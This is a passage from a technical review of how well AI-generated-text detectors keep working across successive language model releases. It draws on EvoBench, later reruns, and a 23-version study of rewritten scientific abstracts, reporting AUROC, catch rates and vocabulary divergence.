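| Claude Sonnet, February to October 2024 | 0.85 → 0.76 | 0.80 → 0.73 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 to the latest version tested | 0.80 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.77 |
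| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.83 → 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 to 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.89 → 0.88 | 0.80 → 0.81 |
| Qwen 1.5 to 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.80 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.73 |

Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on text from Claude Haiku fell by 0.25 in about seven months. Over a longer period, it barely changed on GPT-4 and rose on Qwen. RADAR's AUROC hardly changed on Haiku but fell by 0.07 on GPT-4.

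A model's version name was a poor predictor of whether detection scores would fall. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.85 on Claude 3 Sonnet and 0.86 on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.76 on the October 2024 update, which was still called Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To summarise all 14 detectors, Yu and colleagues define a metric called Evolving Model Generalization (EMG). They take one version in each family as the base, subtract the detector's AUROC on the base from its AUROC on every other version, and compute

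$$\mathrm{EMG}=100\times\frac{\mu}{\sigma+1}$$

where $\mu$ is the average of those changes and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. For Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o, the four changes are −0.026, −0.065, −0.058 and +0.003. Their average is −0.037 and their standard deviation 0.027, so the EMG is −3.6. Because $\sigma$ is usually small next to 1, the EMG is roughly the average change in hundredths of AUROC. Putting the versions in a different order would not alter it, so it can't serve as a rate of decay.

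By this metric, all 14 detectors lost accuracy on the Claude Haiku family, 11 on Claude Sonnet, and 8 on GPT-4. Thirteen lost accuracy on GPT-4o, but none by more than 4.1. Ten improved on Qwen and 12 on Llama 3, so later releases of the open models in this test were usually a little easier to detect.

A positive EMG does not always mean that a detector has become more useful. The highest average over all families, +3.9, belongs to a detector that scores text by entropy alone. Its AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.46 on all three models that Yu and colleagues used for repeat runs. When a detector's AUROC is below 0.5, a small rise brings it closer to random guessing but still counts as an improvement in EMG.

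### What else changes between EvoBench's versions

The averages hide large differences between datasets. Fast-DetectGPT seems stable on GPT-4 because its losses and gains cancelled out. Between June 2023 and April 2024, its AUROC fell by 0.09 on news, 0.07 on stories and 0.04 on biomedical answers, and rose by 0.08 on social media posts and 0.04 on peer reviews. On social media it had started at 0.49, which is no better than chance. With GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the loss was in news, where AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.70, while social media stayed at 0.58.

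On Claude Haiku, by contrast, Fast-DetectGPT lost accuracy in every dataset. The smallest loss was on stories, from 1.00 to 0.92, and the largest was on peer reviews, from 0.94 to 0.46. Yu and colleagues print one pair of answers that shows the change in style. When asked whether the number of acupuncture needles matters for neck pain, the March version began by saying that acupuncture can be effective. The October version began with "Research suggests" and went on to call for further studies, which is closer to how research abstracts sound. One pair proves little, but it illustrates how an update can bring a model's writing closer to the human texts in one dataset.

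Some of EvoBench's comparisons mix model size with release date. The Llama 3 family includes models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC falls steadily with size, from 0.94 on the smallest to 0.88 on the newest 70-billion model. The family's positive EMG comes from the 1- and 3-billion models, which were released after the 8-billion base but are easier to detect. From the older 70-billion model to the newer one, AUROC falls by about 0.01.

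The Haiku family has a similar problem. Its published EMG of −13.2 for Fast-DetectGPT can be reproduced only by counting Claude 3 Opus as a later version, although Opus is a larger model and its date stamp is a week earlier than that of the Haiku base. Without Opus, the EMG would be −25.6. Yu and colleagues also cite the difference between Haiku and Opus as evidence that more advanced models are harder to detect. That may be right, but a difference in capability or size at one moment doesn't show how a detector's accuracy changes over time. The Qwen series avoids this problem because all three models have about 7 billion parameters, and detection became slightly easier across that series.

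The choice of base version could also exaggerate the decline. Yu and colleagues chose the version that existing benchmarks had tested most. If benchmark builders favour versions on which detectors do well, detectors will score high on the base version and their results on other versions will look worse by comparison. Yu and colleagues suggest that detectors overfit to the widely tested versions. But Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR came out in 2023, before Claude 3 and GPT-4o existed, so overfitting can't literally explain their losses on Claude and GPT-4o. More likely, the base versions happened to resemble the detectors' scoring models or training data more than the later versions did.

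Chance matters less, at least for the larger changes. By a standard formula, an AUROC of 0.80 measured on 150 texts of each kind has a standard error of about 0.026, so the result for a single dataset could easily be off by 0.05. The five-dataset averages vary less. When Yu and colleagues had three models write their texts a second time, no detector's average moved by more than 0.021, and most moved by less than 0.01. The changes on Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-4o are well outside that range, but Fast-DetectGPT's change of 0.016 on GPT-4 is within it.

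EvoBench reports all its results as AUROCs, so people who screen texts can't tell from them how many machine texts each detector would still catch at a strict threshold.

### Other tests on dated versions

An earlier check found no decay. Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023), in *M4*, trained an XLM-R classifier (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa) on answers that ChatGPT gave in March 2023 to questions from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum. They put the same questions to ChatGPT again in September, with the same prompts, and the March classifier caught 99.8% of the new answers. Of the texts it flagged, 99.0% were machine-written. A classifier trained on the September answers did a little worse on the March ones, catching 92.0% of them.

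This is a favourable case because it involves one forum, one set of questions and a classifier trained on exactly that kind of text. In the same paper, switching vendors hurt detection far more than six months of updates did. Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on text from ChatGPT and two other commercial models, and these classifiers caught fewer than half of the texts from BLOOMz, an open model from the same period. BLOOMz was no more advanced than ChatGPT, but its developers had fine-tuned it mainly on standard language-processing tasks, and it wrote differently.

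Liu and colleagues reran part of EvoBench in 2026 with other detectors and one more model family, Gemini 1.5 Flash, using only the news, story and biomedical datasets. WaveDetect, their own detector, treats the probabilities that a small language model gives to each token as a signal and uses a wavelet transform to split it into fast and slow fluctuations. An image-recognition network then classifies the resulting map. Its training data came from RAID, whose generators are all older than GPT-4o. The table shows each detector's mean AUROC over the versions in a family, with the largest change between versions in brackets.

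| Detector | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 detector (large) | 0.62 (0.15) | 0.69 (0.04) | 0.69 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.55) |
| RADAR | 0.79 (0.03) | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.07) | 0.73 (0.03) |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.76 (0.07) | 0.76 (0.02) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.74 (0.11) |
| Binoculars | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.83 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.06) | 0.80 (0.08) |
| WaveDetect | 0.85 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.88 (0.07) | 0.78 (0.09) |

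The changes in brackets have no sign, so they show how much a score changed but not whether it fell. The rerun found the same main pattern as the original, with GPT-4's updates making little difference and Claude Sonnet's making more. It also shows that the effect depends heavily on the detector. Scores for Binoculars and WaveDetect hardly changed across the GPT-4o versions, even though WaveDetect had never trained on text from GPT-4o.

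The two sets of results differ in detail. On these three datasets, the figures from Yu and colleagues give Fast-DetectGPT a mean AUROC of about 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.85 for GPT-4, while Liu and colleagues report 0.76 for both. Liu and colleagues may have used a different scoring model or pooled the three genres before computing the AUROC. The two teams tested a detector of the same name on the same benchmark, yet their scores differ by as much as most updates change them. Scores from different papers are therefore unreliable for drawing a trend line.

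The GPT-2 detector's result on Gemini is the strangest in the table. The family has three versions, so a mean of 0.31 with a gap of 0.55 implies an AUROC of about 0.13 or lower on at least one of them. For that version, the detector must have ranked the human text as more machine-like in about 87% or more of human-Gemini pairs. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of at least 0.87, which by the bound on AUROC implies a total variation distance of about 0.49 or more between the two kinds of text. A frozen detector can therefore do worse than chance on text that is still easy to tell from human writing.

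Other reruns compare generators from different vendors and years, and they do not show a steady decline. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a toolkit for running many public detectors, Fast-DetectGPT has an average AUROC of 0.92 on ChatGPT, 0.85 on GPT-4 and 0.96 on Claude 3. RADAR's averages on the same texts are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.82, so Claude 3 is the easiest of the three for Fast-DetectGPT to detect and the hardest for RADAR. Results for GPT-4o depend on the texts. In three comparisons, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC is 0.10 to 0.13 lower on GPT-4o than on ChatGPT. In a separate collection, its AUROC on GPT-4o is only 0.02 lower than on GPT-3.5 for news and 0.01 lower for stories.

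RAID can't extend the record to newer models, and Liu and colleagues describe its generators as relatively old or weak. Results on RAID still show that older models aren't always easier to detect. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.78 on GPT-2, 0.95 on both GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and 0.90 on GPT-4. Training a model for chat also made its text easier to detect. Binoculars scored 0.70 on the plain version of the open model Mistral and 0.90 on the chat version. For MPT, another open model, the scores were 0.58 and 0.76. A frozen detector tested first on a plain model and then on a newer chat model would therefore seem to improve over time.

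### Whether the detector or the text is to blame

A falling score shows that a frozen detector has stopped working on a new model's text, which may be all its users need to know. It doesn't show whether the cause is mismatch or convergence. In *Benchmarking AI Text Detection*, Pudasaini, Miralles and colleagues (2025) found RADAR, ArguGPT and OpenAI's detector unreliable, particularly on new genres and on text altered to evade detection. That is a good reason not to rely on these detectors, but it doesn't show whether newer models write more like people.

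When one detector fails on a new model's texts, another detector's success on the same texts is enough to show that a usable difference from human writing remains. On Claude Haiku's peer reviews, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 0.94 for the March 2024 version to 0.46 for the October version, while RADAR rose from 0.67 to 0.82. On news, Fast-DetectGPT fell from 1.00 to 0.84 and RADAR stayed at about 1.00. The October texts had lost the feature that Fast-DetectGPT measures, but they could still be distinguished from human writing.

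The same pattern appears on GPT-4o's news articles, where Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell to 0.70 and RADAR's stayed at 0.99. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025) reports results for two more detectors on EvoBench's GPT-4o news. DeTeCtive, an existing detector, had an AUROC of 0.75. The paper's own method, which learns a compact region containing machine text and treats anything outside it as human, was trained on RAID's older generators and separated the GPT-4o articles from the human ones perfectly. On a set this small, the perfect score may partly reflect formatting or where the texts were cut off, rather than the prose itself.

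Fu and colleagues controlled more carefully for such shortcuts. Almost all the human texts in their benchmark, MIRAGE, were written before 2021. They removed line breaks from every text and kept machine texts between 90 and 220 words long. The 17 models continued a human opening, polished a complete human text or paraphrased one. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.78 on the continuations, 0.57 on the polished texts and 0.55 on the paraphrases. With the same generators, its AUROC was therefore at least 0.20 lower on polished or paraphrased texts than on continuations, over three times the drop it showed on GPT-4o's updates in EvoBench.

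They then trained their own detector from GPT-Neo-2.7B, the same 2021 model that Fast-DetectGPT uses for scoring. Training moves the curvature scores of human texts towards zero and those of machine texts towards a target of 100. The training data were 500 human texts and versions of them polished by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is older than all 17 models in the test. The AUROC rose to 0.95 on continuations, 0.93 on polished texts and 0.92 on paraphrases. At a 5% FPR, the share of polished texts caught rose from 12% to 78%.

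A detector that catches 78% of machine texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones implies a total variation distance of at least 0.73 between the two kinds of text. The polished texts on which Fast-DetectGPT did little better than guessing were therefore still quite different from human writing. The result also shows that a detector trained only on an old model can work on much newer ones if it learns features that the old and new models share. However, Fu and colleagues report averages over all 17 models, which could hide a failure on one of them, and they tested their own detector on their own benchmark.

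EvoBench contains two partial repairs that also suggest a mismatch between the scoring model and the generator reduces accuracy. In one, Yu and colleagues replaced Fast-DetectGPT's scoring model, Llama-2-7B in this experiment, with Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a pruned relative. The average AUROC on text from pruned Llama models rose from 0.68 to 0.89. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B generated some of that text, so this is close to the ideal case in which the generator scores its own text.

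EvoBench added text from the first version in a model family to the training data of trained detectors, then tested them on later versions. This raised Text Fluoroscopy's AUROC on later GPT-4 versions by about 0.05, from 0.81 to 0.86 for the November 2023 version. On later GPT-4o versions, the gain was only about 0.01. This small gain might mean that GPT-4o's text had become more like human writing, or that its later versions had become less like the first. Training on the later versions would help distinguish between these explanations, but EvoBench does not include that test.

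The newest generators in these benchmark reruns date from early 2025, several generations behind the models in use in late 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno included later models when they ran four unchanged public detectors, including RADAR and the GPT-2 detector, on abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions released up to August 2026. At a 1% false positive rate, each detector missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every version, including the oldest.

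## A release-by-release study of 23 model versions

Nakajima and Mizuno's October 2026 study covers 23 model versions from three vendors over three years. They trained their own detectors, so they could choose which versions each one learned from and then test it on text from earlier and later releases. A tester using an unchanged public detector can't control which models it learned from. The study also reports catch rates at a strict threshold, which EvoBench does not.

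### The texts and the detectors

The human texts are abstracts that PNAS, a multidisciplinary science journal, published between 2009 and 2018, several years before ChatGPT. Nakajima and Mizuno drew 4,000 of them, 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences, and had every model version rewrite all 4,000. Fourteen versions are OpenAI's, from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to three GPT-5.6 models released in June 2026. Four are Meta's, from Llama 3.1 to Muse-Glimmer, and five are Alibaba's, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8. Muse-Glimmer and Qwen3.8 both date from August 2026.

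To rewrite each abstract, the model first reduced it to a list of key points. It then expanded the list, without access to the original, into a single paragraph of at most 250 words. The resulting sentences are therefore largely the model's, although the content is the human author's.

Nakajima and Mizuno discarded 47 of the 92,000 requested rewrites for being empty or cut off. They then converted all the human and machine texts to the same plain typography. The human abstracts had come through a publishing database with straight quotation marks and double hyphens, while many rewrites had curved quotation marks and proper dashes. Without this conversion, a detector could have separated the two by their punctuation characters alone.

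Every detector is a RoBERTa-base classifier trained on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, and tested on 791 other papers. A detector for several versions is therefore trained on fewer rewrites from each. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the training and testing with ten random divisions of the papers and averaged the results. They set each threshold at the score that flags 1% of a separate set of abstracts that no model had rewritten.

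### Public detectors on the same abstracts

At a 1% FPR, the four public detectors had median TPRs across the 23 versions of 0.1% (OpenAI's GPT-2 detector), 0.5% (RADAR), 2.5% (Binoculars) and 4.3% (Fast-DetectGPT). The table gives the TPRs for ten of the versions.

| Version | Date | GPT-2 detector | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | under 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
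| GPT-4o | Nov. 2024 | 0.2% | 2.9% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 | Aug. 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | June 2026 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 1.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% | 14.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr. 2025 | 1.7% | 17.0% | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer | Aug. 2026 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | Sept. 2024 | 1.6% | 9.1% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | Feb. 2026 | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
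| Qwen3.8 | Aug. 2026 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% |

These detectors had little accuracy to lose. On GPT-4, the oldest version, three of the four caught at most 0.1% of its rewrites, while flagging texts at random would have caught 1%. Those three were therefore less likely to flag GPT-4's rewrites than abstracts written by humans.

The later figures don't fall steadily either. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both improved between GPT-4 and the last GPT-4o, caught almost no GPT-5 text, and then partly recovered on later models. On Meta's models, all four detectors improved over three Llama releases before failing on Muse-Glimmer. RADAR comes closest to a steady decline on OpenAI's models, with TPRs of up to 6.8% on the GPT-4o versions and at most 0.2% from GPT-5 onwards, but it was already useless for screening because it missed 93% of rewrites even at its best.

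The strict threshold explains only part of this. Median AUROCs ranged from 0.55 for the GPT-2 detector to 0.67 for Binoculars, so the detectors ranked rewrites above human abstracts only a little more often than chance. The highest AUROC was RADAR's 0.90 on Llama 4 Maverick, where it detected only 17% of the rewrites. Scientific rewrites are hard for these tools to classify, as polished human texts were in the tests by Fu and colleagues.

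### Training on earlier versions only

Because the public detectors failed from the start, they say little about decay. The trained detectors began with nearly perfect accuracy on these abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno tested them in four situations that a journal might face:

- The detector has trained on the version it is judging.
- It has trained on that version and all earlier ones from the same vendor.
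- It has trained only on the vendor's earlier versions, as happens when a model has just come out.
- It trained on the vendor's first version in the study and nobody has updated it since.

In the first situation, the TPR was between 97.4% and 100% for all 23 versions. Adding the vendor's earlier versions to the training data barely lowered the TPR, which then had a median of 99.3%. The inequality that links TPR to total variation distance implies that every version's rewrites were at a distance of at least 0.96 from the human abstracts. Even the models from mid-2026 can therefore have converged only very slightly toward human writing in this test.

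In the third situation, the detector is trained only on earlier versions. This applies to 20 releases, since each vendor's first version has no predecessor in the study. For 18 of those releases, the TPR stayed above 85%, with a median of 95.4%. Some of these releases involved large technical changes. Llama 4 introduced a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token, but a detector trained on two Llama 3 models still caught 99.2% of its rewrites. The TPR for Qwen3, which also had a new architecture, was 94.7%.

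The other two releases were GPT-5, where the TPR fell to 26.6%, and Muse-Glimmer, where it fell to 3.8%. The detector largely recovered by the next release in OpenAI's line, catching 85.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5.1. Its training data for that test came from seven earlier versions, including about 450 rewrites by GPT-5.

A looser threshold would have helped with GPT-5 but not much with Muse-Glimmer. At a 5% false positive rate, the detectors caught 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. At 0.5%, they caught 19.0% and 2.2%.

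Detectors trained on a vendor's first version and never updated differed widely in how well they caught text from later versions. One trained on GPT-4 caught at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onwards, while one trained on Qwen2.5 still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8. GPT-5 came out 26 months after GPT-4, and Qwen3.8 23 months after Qwen2.5, so the age of the detector explains little of the difference.

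### Why a change of vocabulary causes a sudden failure

A simpler detector makes the failure easier to understand. Nakajima and Mizuno built one that uses only the words in each sentence. From the training texts, it estimates the probability that a word $w$ occurs in a machine-written sentence, $p_w^{\mathrm{AI}}$, and in a human one, $p_w^{\mathrm{H}}$. It then scores a sentence $s$ by

$$\mathrm{LLR}(s)=\sum_{w}\left[x_w\log\frac{p_w^{\mathrm{AI}}}{p_w^{\mathrm{H}}}+(1-x_w)\log\frac{1-p_w^{\mathrm{AI}}}{1-p_w^{\mathrm{H}}}\right]$$

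where $x_w$ is 1 if the word occurs in the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. The score of an abstract rises with the average over its sentences.

Suppose a word occurs in 4% of an old model's sentences and 1% of human ones. Each sentence with the word adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the detector's score, and each sentence without it subtracts about 0.03. If the next model uses the word as rarely as people do, the word no longer helps distinguish machine text from human text. If the new model overuses some other word instead, that word doesn't raise the score, because it was equally common in the old machine text and in human text. A few hundred such changes can lower most abstracts' scores below the threshold.

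This detector caught a median of 92.9% of rewrites when trained and tested on the same version, so vocabulary alone is enough to identify most of them. It caught 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's when trained only on earlier versions, so the failures on these two models are not specific to RoBERTa.

Two people also noticed differences between versions when they compared 40 abstracts with rewrites of each by GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick, without knowing which model wrote which. GPT-5 added em dashes in 13 of its 40 rewrites, and Llama added them in none. Llama used "we" less often than the human author in 28 of its 40 rewrites, compared with 7 of 40 for GPT-5. Some patterns were common to both models, such as using "findings" more often than the original. A detector that relies on shared patterns will transfer between these two models, but one that looks for missing uses of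 "we" will do badly on GPT-5.

Muse-Glimmer also has a different origin from the three Llama models before it in the series. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's technical report on the model, developers trained it to reproduce the token probabilities of Muse Spark, a much larger Meta model, for the first 95% of its initial training. Later stages used Muse Spark's answers and its feedback on the smaller model's own text. Muse-Glimmer uses the tokenizer from Llama 4, which divides text into tokens, but it is not a further-trained Llama. It is the fourth release in the series because Meta published it, and a detector trained on the three Llama models had no Muse Spark text in its training data.

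When Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector on all 22 earlier versions from the three vendors, with the same total number of rewrites, it caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, compared with 3.8% for the detector trained on only one vendor's versions. A company that collects text from many vendors would therefore probably start with a better detector. But broader training did not help with GPT-5. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions caught 26.7% of its rewrites, almost exactly the same as one trained only on OpenAI's earlier versions.

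### Testing every version against every other

Nakajima and Mizuno also trained one detector on each version and tested it on all 23, for 529 combinations. Detection rates depended more on the models' generation than on their vendor. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from the same month. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4, which belongs to OpenAI's next generation of models.

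Detectors trained on newer models failed on older ones almost as often as the reverse. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. Among the 104 pairs of versions from the same vendor with different dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught fewer than half of the later version's rewrites in 47 pairs, and the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's in 41.

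Detectors trained on older models' text failed on newer text, and the reverse was also true, which suggests that the models write differently from each other, with neither necessarily closer to people. If newer text were harder to detect because it was more human, we would expect detectors trained on it to also do well on the cruder old text. Solaiman and colleagues found roughly that pattern with the four sizes of GPT-2. Journals receive manuscripts written with both old and new models, so a detector retrained only on the newest release may miss text from the older ones.

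To test whether vocabulary explains these results, Nakajima and Mizuno measured how far apart any two versions are in their use of words. They pooled each version's rewrites and computed the share of the total that each word makes up. For two versions with word distributions $P$ and $Q$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\frac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\frac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

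Here $M$ is the average of the two distributions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence with base-2 logarithms. The JSD is 0 if the two versions have the same word frequencies and 1 if they have no words in common.

For example, suppose two models use only the verbs "show", "find" and "reveal". One uses them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and the other 20%, 30% and 50%. The average is 40%, 30% and 30%. The models' divergences from this average are 0.192 and 0.168, and the JSD is the mean of the two, 0.18. "Find" contributes nothing because both models use it equally often.

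Across the 253 pairs of versions, those with a larger JSD tended to have a lower TPR, averaged over the two directions. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that ranking the pairs by JSD exactly reversed their ranking by TPR. It was −0.92 for pairs from the same vendor and −0.74 for pairs from different vendors. The pairs are not independent, since each version appears in 22 of them, so Nakajima and Mizuno shuffled the version labels 10,000 times and recomputed the correlation each time. No shuffle produced a correlation as strong.

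Versions released far apart in time might differ in both vocabulary and other ways, so the researchers also adjusted for the gap between release dates. The correlation was then −0.79, and −0.80 after also adjusting for vendor and length. The time between two releases therefore doesn't determine how different they are to a detector. The two releases with the greatest vocabulary distance from their vendor's nearest earlier version were GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, the same two that the detectors failed on.

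Ren and colleagues found a similar relationship on a different set of abstracts, from arXiv, with a different measure. They trained a simple classifier to tell two models' sentences apart and used its error rate to measure how similar the models were. The more often the classifier confused two models, the better a detector trained on one worked on the other, with a correlation of 0.755. That figure comes from only ten pairs of models, and they call the analysis noisy. Their detectors also failed less severely. One trained on Llama 3.3 caught 55% of the sentences rewritten by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. But they used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which allows many more false accusations than a threshold set for a 1% FPR.

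Nakajima and Mizuno suggest using the JSD as an early warning that a detector may need to be checked again after a new release. This has doubtful practical value when the detector itself is available, because computing the JSD requires a sample of rewrites from the new version, and anyone with that sample can run the detector on it and see how many it catches. The JSD is more useful as an explanation. It compares two sets of machine text and no human writing, so a high value points to mismatch but is not evidence for or against convergence.

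### The cost of covering every version

A cautious journal could collect rewrites from all 23 versions. Nakajima and Mizuno simulated two ways of using them. The first runs a separate detector for each version and flags an abstract if any detector does. The second trains one pooled detector on rewrites from all the versions.

The 23 separate detectors caught at least 98.6% of every version's rewrites, but together they flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. Each has a false positive rate of 1%, so together they would flag about 21% if their errors were independent. The actual figure is lower because several detectors often flag the same human abstract. The share of human abstracts flagged was 1.4% with only the oldest version's detector and rose as Nakajima and Mizuno added the others in order of release.

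The pooled detector wrongly flagged 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of rewrites. The misses were concentrated in a few versions. It missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, 8.8% of Qwen2.5's and 6.6% of GPT-5.6 Terra's.

Part of the difference between the two systems comes from their different thresholds. To compare them fairly, Nakajima and Mizuno converted each detector's scores to percentiles among human abstracts, took the highest percentile for each text, and set a single threshold for it. Together, the 23 detectors then flagged 1.1% of human abstracts and still missed 16.4% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. The table applies these rates to 1,000 submissions, of which Muse-Glimmer rewrote 100.

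| System | Rewrites caught, of 100 | Human abstracts flagged, of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 99 | 107 |
| 23 detectors, one common threshold | 84 | 10 |
| One pooled detector | 66 | 7 |

With separate thresholds, more than half of the accusations would be false. With a common threshold, the 23 detectors catch 18 more rewrites than the pooled detector but also produce about three more false accusations.

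It isn't clear why the pooled detector did so badly on Muse-Glimmer. Only about 140 of its training texts came from that model, which may be too few, but when Nakajima and Mizuno trained a pooled detector on every available rewrite, including more than 3,000 by Muse-Glimmer, it still missed 37.9% of the model's texts on average. The ten results ranged from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how they divided the papers, so a better training procedure might do much better. Even the lowest miss rate was about four times the 2.6% of a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone.

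### A commercial detector on the same texts

Pangram, the commercial detector that NeurIPS used, had no special training on these abstracts. In September 2026, Nakajima and Mizuno sent it 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites from each model version. Pangram labels a text as fully human-written, AI-assisted or fully AI-generated, and they counted a rewrite as missed only if Pangram labeled it fully human-written.

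Pangram wrongly flagged one of the 5,000 human abstracts, a false positive rate of 0.02%. It missed about 32% of the rewrites across all 23 versions, ranging from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. Its threshold is far stricter than one set for a 1% false positive rate, so its miss rates are not comparable with those of the study's own detectors. Nakajima and Mizuno used the vendor's default setting. A less strict setting would presumably catch more of the rewrites but wrongly flag more human abstracts.

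GPT-5 was one of the two releases that defeated detectors trained only on earlier versions, yet it was the easiest version for Pangram to detect, most likely because there had been time to train Pangram on GPT-5 text. Ren and colleagues date the Pangram version in this test, 3.3.2, to May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer. They also saw detection of GPT-5.4 improve after that update. Pangram's training data are not public, but they can't have included text from Muse-Glimmer, which did not yet exist.

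How closely each model followed the original abstracts may also have affected how easily its text was detected. Nakajima and Mizuno measured how close each rewrite was in meaning to its original, on a scale where two unrelated abstracts average 0.11. GPT-5's rewrites were the least faithful, averaging 0.90, and those of Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 were the most faithful, at 0.95. Muse-Glimmer also kept the largest share of the original numbers. A rewrite that stays closer to the human abstract leaves less room for the model's own writing patterns. Muse-Glimmer and Qwen2.5 were the two hardest versions for the pooled detector, which is consistent with this explanation, although the differences in faithfulness are small.

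Pangram's miss rate had no significant relationship with release date. The rank correlation was 0.25 (p = 0.25), where a positive value means more misses on newer versions. This is weak evidence that no trend exists, because with only 23 versions the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, by a standard approximation. Pangram's vendor also keeps updating it, so a single test shows which versions the latest update covers, and even a clear trend would not show how a frozen detector loses accuracy over time.

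The miss rate also varied by field. Pangram missed 45.2% of rewrites in the health sciences and 26.5% in the social sciences, with the other two fields in between. A biomedical journal that relied on the overall miss rate would therefore overestimate how many rewrites its screening catches.

### Other prompts, vendors and settings

All of these results come from English abstracts in one journal, and the machine text was rewritten from human work. Successive models may differ in other ways when they write an abstract from a title or an essay from a question. The study also omits some of the models scientists use most. Nakajima and Mizuno excluded Anthropic's Claude because of the company's requirements for the use of its outputs, and they did not test Google's Gemini. Ren and colleagues tested five Gemini models and found that detectors transferred better among them than between vendors. That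 finding is closer to the results for most releases here than to those for GPT-5 or Muse-Glimmer.

Nakajima and Mizuno also changed how they ran the models at one of the two breaks. For OpenAI's models up to GPT-4.1, they set a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and a limit of 2,048 tokens. From GPT-5 onwards, they used the vendor's defaults and a limit of 4,096 tokens, because these models use tokens for internal reasoning before they answer. The default temperature was also 1.0 and few answers reached either limit, so those settings are unlikely to explain the break, but the reasoning might. The study can't separate the effect of a new generation from the effect of reasoning before answering, although people who screen manuscripts encounter both together.

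The prompt made a large difference to the detection rate. Nakajima and Mizuno repeated the test on 500 abstracts with two shorter prompts. One asked the model to rewrite the paragraph in academic language, and the other asked it to improve clarity and coherence. Both gave the model the original text, so more of the author's wording could survive. For comparison, they also reran the two-step prompt on 500 abstracts. The figures in the table are TPRs at a 1% FPR.

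| | Two-step, all abstracts | Two-step, 500 | Academic language, 500 | Clarity, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same version, median | 99.9% | 97.3% | 88.1% | 75.9% |
| Trained on the same version, lowest | 97.4% | 74.3% | 54.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-5, trained on GPT-5 | 100% | 99.0% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5, trained on earlier OpenAI versions | 26.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| Muse-Glimmer, trained on Muse-Glimmer | 97.4% | 84.6% | 77.1% | 75.3% |
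| Muse-Glimmer, trained on earlier Meta versions | 3.8% | 2.6% | 15.3% | 7.1% |

Both breaks appear under every prompt, so the two-step procedure did not create them. JSD and TPR also remain negatively correlated, with rank correlations of −0.66 for the academic-language prompt and −0.73 for the clarity prompt.

However, median detection of matched versions fell from 97.3% under the two-step prompt to 75.9% under the clarity prompt, with equal amounts of training data. For one version it fell to 36.6%. Lightly edited text is probably closer to human text because a human wrote much of it. A larger training set might recover part of the loss, since cutting the number of papers had by itself lowered Muse-Glimmer's figure from 97.4% to 84.6%. Detection may therefore be poor for authors who ask a model only to tidy a draft, whichever model they use and even if the detector is fully up to date.

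All the trained detectors except the word-based one are also of a single, fairly small type, and a different design might carry over better from old models to new ones. Fu and colleagues' detector carried over well on average, but all the models in their test predate GPT-5, so it was not tested on either of the two releases that caused trouble here.

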